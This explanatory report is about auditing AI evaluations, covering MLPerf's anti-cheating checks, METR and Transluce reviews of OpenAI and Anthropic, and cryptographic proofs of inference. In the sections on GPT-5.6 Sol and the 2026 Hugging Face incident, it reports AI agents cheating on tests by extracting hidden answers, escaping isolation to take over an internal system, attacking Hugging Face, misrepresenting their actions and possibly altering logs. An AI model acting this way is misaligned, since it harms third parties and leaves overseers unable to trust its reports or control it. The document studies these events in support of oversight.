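If a test draws 1,000 queries at random, with replacement, from a set of 1,000, about 632 will be different and the other 368 will be repeats. A system that saved its answers could look up the repeats and, if lookups took no time, finish in about 63% of the normal time. MLPerf bans this because the repeats come from the small size of the test set, and real users might rarely send the same query twice.

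One compliance test compares a run containing repeated queries with a run of unique queries. If the run with repeats is significantly faster, the system is probably storing answers. Another test replaces the usual data with a custom set, for which a submitter is unlikely to have prepared answers. A third logs the answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run, which can expose a system that guesses when only speed is measured.

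These tests covered language models unevenly in 2024. ResNet-50, an image recognition model, required three compliance tests, while Llama 2 70B required one and GPT-J required none.

The audit adds a check that doesn't depend on the queries. The auditor has the submitter alter the model slightly and run it again. Changing some of the model's weights, for example, should lower its accuracy but leave its speed about the same, because the system still has to do the same amount of arithmetic.

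| Result after the alteration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls and speed is about the same | The system is computing its answers |
| Accuracy doesn't change | The system is returning stored answers, or the alteration was too small |
| Speed falls | The system may have a shortcut that works only for the original model |

The auditor has to choose the alteration carefully. A tiny change might not affect any answers, and removing whole layers would make even a system that follows the rules faster by reducing the arithmetic.

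### Tests for narrow tuning

A system can compute every answer and still use software optimizations that help only on the benchmark. To rule this out, the submitter has to show that an optimization also works on other models.

A program that combines two calculations into one whenever they occur together should speed up many models, so customers would benefit too. If the program instead looks for the name of a layer in the benchmark's model, it won't speed up a customer's model that uses different names. Both versions could give exactly the same MLPerf result. The altered-model check might not tell them apart if the layer names stayed the same, but running a second model would.

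The submitter presumably knows which other models suit its optimization, so an auditor should choose at least one of the other models to test. An optimization can reasonably help some models more than others, so a fixed percentage would be of little use. The auditor has to judge whether the benefit is broad enough.

MLPerf's rules sometimes limit narrow tuning. For a 2026 test of the language model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons (2026) allowed a technique in which a small add-on predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them, which saves time when the predictions are correct. The rules set the number of prediction steps at three and ban further training of the add-on, because a submitter could otherwise train it to predict answers to the benchmark's questions.

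The potential gain is large. If each guess has an independent chance p of being accepted, and the first wrong guess ends the sequence, each check by the main model yields on average

1 + p + p² + p³ tokens.

Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases this by 36%, from 2.53 tokens to 3.44. The main model would be no faster, and customers with other questions might see little of the improvement.

### Competitors review each other

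Most of the scrutiny comes from other submitters. According to the May 2024 policies, MLPerf ranks submitters by number of results and pairs neighbours on the list, so each reviews at least one other. During the review, every submitter can also see all the others' code and results, but the public cannot.

A reviewer who finds a problem files an objection that cites the lines of code and the rule they break. The two companies first try to settle it themselves. If they can't, a review committee decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote, with one vote per submitting organisation. Companies can vote on objections to their own submissions. The policies describe this as relying on a "balance of interests" rather than on avoiding conflicts of interest.

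Rivals make good reviewers in some respects, because they know the tricks, can read the code, and lose sales if someone else gets away with cheating. But they have little reason to object to a trick they all use.

The votes may also be less balanced than they look. Under the policies, a company and its subsidiaries share one vote, but business partners seem to count separately. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) mentions nine AMD partners in that round. If all nine were submitters, companies with an interest in AMD's hardware would have had ten votes, including AMD's own.

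Submitters also help run the benchmark. The two chairs of its working group work for AMD and Dell, which both submit results. The audit guidelines carry the name Zhihan Jiang, and someone of that name co-wrote the November 2026 post in which NVIDIA (2026) announced that its hardware led a related MLPerf benchmark. Submitters' involvement makes the choice of auditor more important, but it doesn't make the guidelines unfair, and few people outside these companies would have the expertise to write them.

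The general policies don't specify who may conduct an audit or how MLPerf selects submissions for one. Random selection alone would be a weak deterrent if audits were rare. If MLPerf audited one of 25 submitters in each round, a company that cheated in all six rounds over three years would have only a 22% chance of being audited. Rivals' suspicions could help direct audits to the results that most need checking.

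MLCommons still relied on peer review in 2026. Its *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) credits two people with leading that round's review, and *Posts by Neha Mathews* (Mathews, 2026) reports that AMD describes its results as validated through peer review. These sources don't establish that every detail of the 2022 guidelines or the 2024 policies still applied.

### What happens when a result fails

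If the committee upholds an objection, the submitter can correct its code and results before a deadline. If the committee rejects the correction, it can ask the submitter to withdraw the result or move it to the open division. The committee can also exclude a submission it judges deceptive if two-thirds of the submitters vote to do so.

After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and if it passes, the committee appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. The investigator writes a brief report, which stays confidential to the committee. The policies don't specify a penalty at this stage.

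Outsiders learn little about failures. The committee's decisions are confidential, and MLPerf deletes the private repository after the next round. The policies don't require anyone to publish an audit report, and a submitter can withdraw a result shortly before publication without the public seeing it. Readers are still better off than in medicine, where Seife found that inspectors' findings stayed hidden while the faulty results remained in journals. But nobody outside MLPerf can calculate how often audits find problems, or tell whether few failures mean honest submitters or weak checks.

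When MLPerf publishes the results, the code becomes public too. Arunachalam and colleagues provide instructions for reproducing AMD's results, so anyone with suitable hardware can try. Companies can also use the benchmark without review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that such results are unverified. AI developers could easily use the same label for scores nobody else has checked.

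### Using the procedure for language models

An auditor could compare an AI developer's tested system with its description in almost the same way as in MLPerf. The developer would list the model version, prompts, tools, harness and budget, and the auditor would check the list against the run logs. If the report gave a limit of 100,000 tokens per task and the logs showed 200,000, the developer would have to explain the difference in writing. The auditor could also choose which benchmark to rerun.

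The 2% threshold doesn't suit language models, because their scores can vary more between runs. The invented model from the discussion of SWE-bench Verified solves 350 of 500 tasks on average but has only an even chance on 100 of them. Two per cent of 350 is seven tasks, and two runs of the same model would differ by more than seven tasks about 29% of the time. If the developer and the auditor each averaged five runs, their averages would differ by that much less than 3% of the time. An auditor should therefore base the threshold on the number of runs and set it before seeing the new score.

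The altered-model check is harder to use when the weights are secret. In MLPerf's closed division, auditors know which model a submitter should be running. With a secret model, the developer would make the alteration itself, and the auditor would have no independent copy to check it against. Cryptographic or hardware proofs might eventually help.

The auditor could instead alter the questions, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem and working out the new answer. A model that can solve the problem should do about as well as before, while one that memorised the original answer should do worse. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or scores could fall even without memorisation.

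The generality check works for prompts and harnesses. An auditor could ask OpenAI to show that GPT-5's extra prompt on SWE-bench Verified also helps on programming tasks outside the benchmark. If the prompt improved only the benchmark score, customers would gain nothing from it.

Changes after the test are a bigger problem for language models than for hardware, because a company can replace a hosted model overnight but can't alter a chip's circuits once it has sold it. MLPerf lets a company submit a system that isn't yet on sale as a "preview", but the company must submit the finished product in a later round, generally the next one that is at least 140 days away. The product must perform at least as well, allowing for noise, or MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. A similar rule would have required Meta to have the released Maverick rated, and OpenAI to have the released o3 tested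 under the same conditions as its preview. It wouldn't catch a change made after the second test, so auditors would also need to repeat some tests later.

MLCommons now faces part of this problem with its newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which measures AI services through their programming interfaces. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* says, "If it has an API, we can measure it." Results go on a rolling leaderboard, and MLCommons (2026) says the peer review and audit requirements "will remain fully intact". But an auditor can't tell from an interface which chips are behind it, and still needs access to the provider's systems to check the hardware. The older review also takes about three weeks and pairs submitters from the same round, which is hard to fit with results that arrive at any time.

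Peer review would be harder to arrange among AI developers. MLPerf's submitters let rivals read their code because everyone has to do the same and the code becomes public anyway. OpenAI and Google could exchange prompts, harness code and run logs on similar terms, but they probably wouldn't exchange weights. A neutral auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could read any logs that contain dangerous instructions, while rivals reviewed the rest.

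## Reviewers with access to developers' own evaluation records

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown outside reviewers some of the records behind their safety tests. METR took part in all four engagements compared here. Each time, the company chose what METR could see, and METR had to take the company's word for some of the rest.

| Engagement | What METR saw | Time | Developer's control over publication |
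|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model, 2025 | Draft paper, description of the training data, transcripts from a different model | Several weeks | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model, its reasoning, written answers to a checklist | Interim report sent six days before release | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Reviews published a month after the report's first version | Anthropic redacted parts of its own report |
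| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or credits for using its models. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results.

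### A method tried out on another model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could retrain it. To estimate the worst that could happen, OpenAI had first retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety rules. Few outsiders have the equipment or expertise for such experiments, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its method rather than repeat the work.

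The transcripts OpenAI initially shared came from o4-mini, an existing model it had retrained in a similar way. Reviewers could therefore suggest changes before the final experiments. But METR (2025) doesn't mention raw records from gpt-oss-120b itself, and it used OpenAI's published paper to check what had changed. OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

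One of METR's 17 recommendations was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overstate performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

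OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. An auditor normally starts with a dated copy of the plan, but METR had only OpenAI's statement that a plan existed.

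METR had also noticed relevant differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove this from its post. METR discloses the edit and says its conclusions didn't change. But comparing drafts with the final report is one of the best ways to find a change of plan, and this rule prevents a reviewer who finds one from describing it publicly.

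### Written assurances about GPT-5

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can't see how the developer trained it. If training had taught the model to hide its reasoning or deliberately do badly on tests, the evaluator's results could be misleading. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were sound.

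METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though METR found many cases of cheating. In a later summary, METR restates its main finding that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose a risk by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate out of human control.

The checklist answers are attestations by OpenAI's staff, who were well placed to give them. But METR doesn't report comparing the answers with training records, and readers can't check the wording. Lucas Sato of METR lists "specific language about the 'assurance checklist'" among the details left out of the public report, and says none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

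The exact wording of a developer's answers can matter a great deal. A developer's statement that it "did not penalise the model for its reasoning in the final stage of training" could be true even if an earlier stage had taught the model to hide its plans. A reviewer with more access could pick two or three answers at random and ask for the training settings and logs behind them.

### Early checkpoints and the final model

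Reviewers usually have to start before the developer finishes the model. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results from an early checkpoint apply to the released model only if nothing important changed in between. A reviewer could run the same 100 tasks on both versions, which should reveal a large change in ability but could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. It would also help if the developer listed every training stage after the tested checkpoint.

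OpenAI's contracts make such differences hard to publish. In the excerpts OpenAI released, confidential information includes outputs from any model version that isn't public when the assessor wants to publish. An assessor who found dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint but not in the released model would need OpenAI's written permission to report the checkpoint's behaviour.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by assessing a company at regular intervals instead of assessing each model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. METR still needed the developers' approval to publish any non-public information.

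### How excluding runs changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the figure depended almost entirely on one rule.

The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The middle column shows how the choice of calculation would affect an invented model that attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five.

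| Treatment of runs with cheating | Invented model, success on long tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, so METR didn't choose that rule to suit this model. The rule may make the result too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success instead would credit the model with work it didn't do.

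Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The exclusions also depend on what the model did during the test, as when a clinical trial drops patients after they have started treatment. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, dropping those runs makes it look more capable than it is.

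The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on how well METR detects cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a legitimate success. An auditor could read the runs METR flagged and a random sample of the others. The auditor would also need the exact task instructions, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

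OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only to check for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on such information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Reviewing Anthropic's written case

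Anthropic collects its evidence in risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR first reviewed one in October 2025. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

In 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR had the unredacted text, so it could tell readers whether the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version mattered. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

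Publishing a review of each version lets outsiders see how the company's argument changed. In May, METR published another such review, of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. METR promises a further review if the final public text changes in ways that affect its opinion (METR, 2026).

Like other reviews of a developer's reasoning, these are worse at checking whether the evidence is correct. If the report states that a model attempted sabotage in two of 1,000 test runs, a reviewer would need the logs from all 1,000 runs to confirm the figure.

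### Six days with OpenAI's records

METR had the most raw evidence in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had run ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

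OpenAI invited the team for two days, then invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. That search could easily miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

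The team then checked whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If more than 3% of messages came from missing agents, the chance of tracing all 100 sampled messages to a transcript would be less than 5%.

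The researchers still had to rely on OpenAI for several facts:

- OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The team noticed no sign that it had.
- OpenAI attested that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July. The team saw one transcript from that period.
- OpenAI stated that the main model involved was a research model it had never planned to release. The team couldn't run this model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

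METR had earlier recommended much wider access for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately misrepresented, though all the cases they found were small. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, an AI agent may be able to change its own records. Developers could reduce this risk by immediately copying each log entry to storage that the agents can't reach.

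The researchers couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. It made errors that the team missed for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that Sol's work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A second model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let that company's systems process its confidential records.

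OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It also limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because METR needs companies' permission to do the work.

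### How the failure of isolation came to light

OpenAI's stated test conditions included keeping the agents apart from one another. The dates up to 13 July below come from Wijk and colleagues, and those for 16 and 20 July from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gained unauthorised control of an internal OpenAI system |
| 5 July | OpenAI began a security investigation after an outage |
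| 7 July | OpenAI allowed the tests to restart after making changes |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests started communicating |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports |

OpenAI took nine days to start investigating the first problem. It connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly, and a full account took another five weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the internal and outside reports appeared on the same day. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their remit didn't include checking its claims.

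A hacking score is supposed to measure what one agent can do alone. If hundreds of agents share answers and divide up the work, their runs are no longer independent, and a success may be the work of the group. An auditor would separate the runs in which agents communicated from the rest and report a score for each set.

The benchmark was also seriously flawed, since its creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

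OpenAI has spent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying other organisations whose systems they affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the lawsuit but doesn't explain how the state counted the incidents.

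### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also agreed to outside assessment under a voluntary White House accord.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

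METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. "Independent evaluator" therefore covers very different arrangements, even within one company.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

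| Assessor | Work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Assesses whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
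| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Studies models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role is closer to lending OpenAI expertise than to checking its claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

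Transluce's pilot comes closest to an audit of evaluations. Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December to examine selected tests, the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good rule because readers can judge a favourable finding differently if they know OpenAI withheld half of the requested logs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

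Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

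For an audit, the restriction on conversations may be the most damaging. Employees know which tests someone ran twice and which logs never reached the assessors. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This may deter an employee who wants to report a missing log.

### The dismissed researchers

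In early October, before these agreements were final, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

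OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

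Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI is still working with METR, one of the four assessors, although it acknowledges that the work is narrower than METR had proposed.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining employees may now be more cautious with assessors. Before each assessment, OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a rule that lists what employees may tell assessors and protects anyone who follows it. An assessor could then ask every employee who worked on a test whether any runs are missing from the files, and the employees would know whether they were free to answer.

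## Cryptographic and hardware proof of how a test was run

METR and Transluce can check only the records that OpenAI and Anthropic let them see. Cryptographic proofs could let a developer prove certain facts about a test without showing anyone the model's weights. Protected processors could do the same and also hide the auditor's questions from the developer.

### Why both sides keep secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a conflict between developers and evaluators, in which each needs something the other has good reason to withhold. The developer protects its weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and details of its training methods and safeguards. The evaluator protects its test cases and may also want to hide its scoring method. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised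 the American emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. This would have been harder if the company had known less about the test procedure.

Evaluators usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers. As with ARC-AGI, this exposes the questions and leaves the evaluator unsure which model answered. As a first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, so that evaluators could compare the tested version with the released one. But a dishonest developer could give two models the same ID, and preventing this requires an ID that depends on the model's weights.

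A developer can commit to a particular set of weights by publishing their hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later pass off other weights as the ones it meant. An auditor can commit to a secret test in the same way. If the test is short enough to guess, the auditor should add random characters before hashing it.

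### Proving what the weights did

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it performed. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, add a zero-knowledge proof, which is a file that shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of its calculation is correct. A setup program then produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
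2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each input, it makes a proof that the weights with the published hash produce that output.
4. It publishes the proofs together, or combines them into a single proof of the final score, which keeps the individual answers private.
5. Later, a customer can challenge the developer to prove that an answer they received came from the same weights.

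Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If each number in r is equally likely to be any whole number from one to a billion, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The developer must fix C before it learns r, or it could choose an error that r doesn't reveal. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and also hide the numbers.

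The setup in step 1 uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. South and colleagues therefore rely on a public procedure with many contributors, which is secure if at least one of them deleted their share.

The main obstacle in 2024 was the time and storage that proofs required. The largest model tested, part of an image generator, had about a million parameters. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, each token took 46 minutes to prove and the proofs needed a 219-gigabyte key. At that speed, proofs for 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 16 days if made one after another.

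Developers could save work by answering customers immediately and making proofs only when challenged. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its requests and customers challenged 20 requests at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least one challenged answer came from the cheaper model. But a later proof shows only that the committed weights can produce the answer. If both models would have answered "B", the provider passes despite the substitution. Challenges should therefore work better on long answers, which two models are less likely to have in common.

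This method protects only the developer's secret. The developer needs the questions to make the proofs, so the auditor has to hand them over.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

Later systems can handle far larger models. The zkLLM and Sable figures below come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

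| System | Largest language model | Time to make proofs | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices between words. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

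Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. For 500 multiple-choice questions that each filled the 1,024-token limit, making the proofs would take about 78 minutes on one H100 graphics processor (GPU), and checking them would take a little over two hours. According to Help Net Security, the proofs need 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use. That is a lot of extra computing, but it would probably be practical for a short test that decides whether a developer may release a model.

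Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits of FlashProve that Anthropic acknowledges. The system can't handle random sampling or more than 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't cover an agent that works on a programming task for hours. It also reveals the model's architecture, and the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

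Another limit is that FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors can change with the order of the calculations. The proof systems need exact results, so they use a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising for long replies, since a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand tries if the two versions disagreed independently at 7% of positions.

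A developer therefore can't attach such a proof to a score from its ordinary model. It would have to run the test on the whole-number version and report that score. The difference in scores may be small. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The software also has to be correct. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant called Lean to verify the mathematics and one slow checking program, but not the fast checker or the program that makes the proofs. A fault in the fast checker could make it accept a false proof, and a fault in the program that makes the proofs could leak the weights.

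UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says no laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a follow-on design for commercial services. One commitment in that design could cover any number of proofs, while FlashProve's commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Other researchers save work by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to a record of a seven-billion-parameter model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals selected parts of it. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. However, the faster method reveals some of the model's weights to the checker.

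*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for sampled layers of a model with 70 billion parameters, based on a single run. Sampling can miss a small change. If a developer altered one of 80 layers and the checker examined eight at random, the checker would find the change only 10% of the time. The developer must also be unable to predict which layers the checker will examine. A public source of random numbers would help, but the main experiments didn't use one.

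*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving a published evaluation result. It proves that committed weights reach a stated value on a given set of test sequences. But those sequences are public, so the method does not keep an auditor's test private.

### Running the test inside a protected processor

A protected processor runs a program in an enclave, a sealed area of encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to keep the model and the test secret from each other's owners:

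1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test cases.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and publishes a signed record of both.
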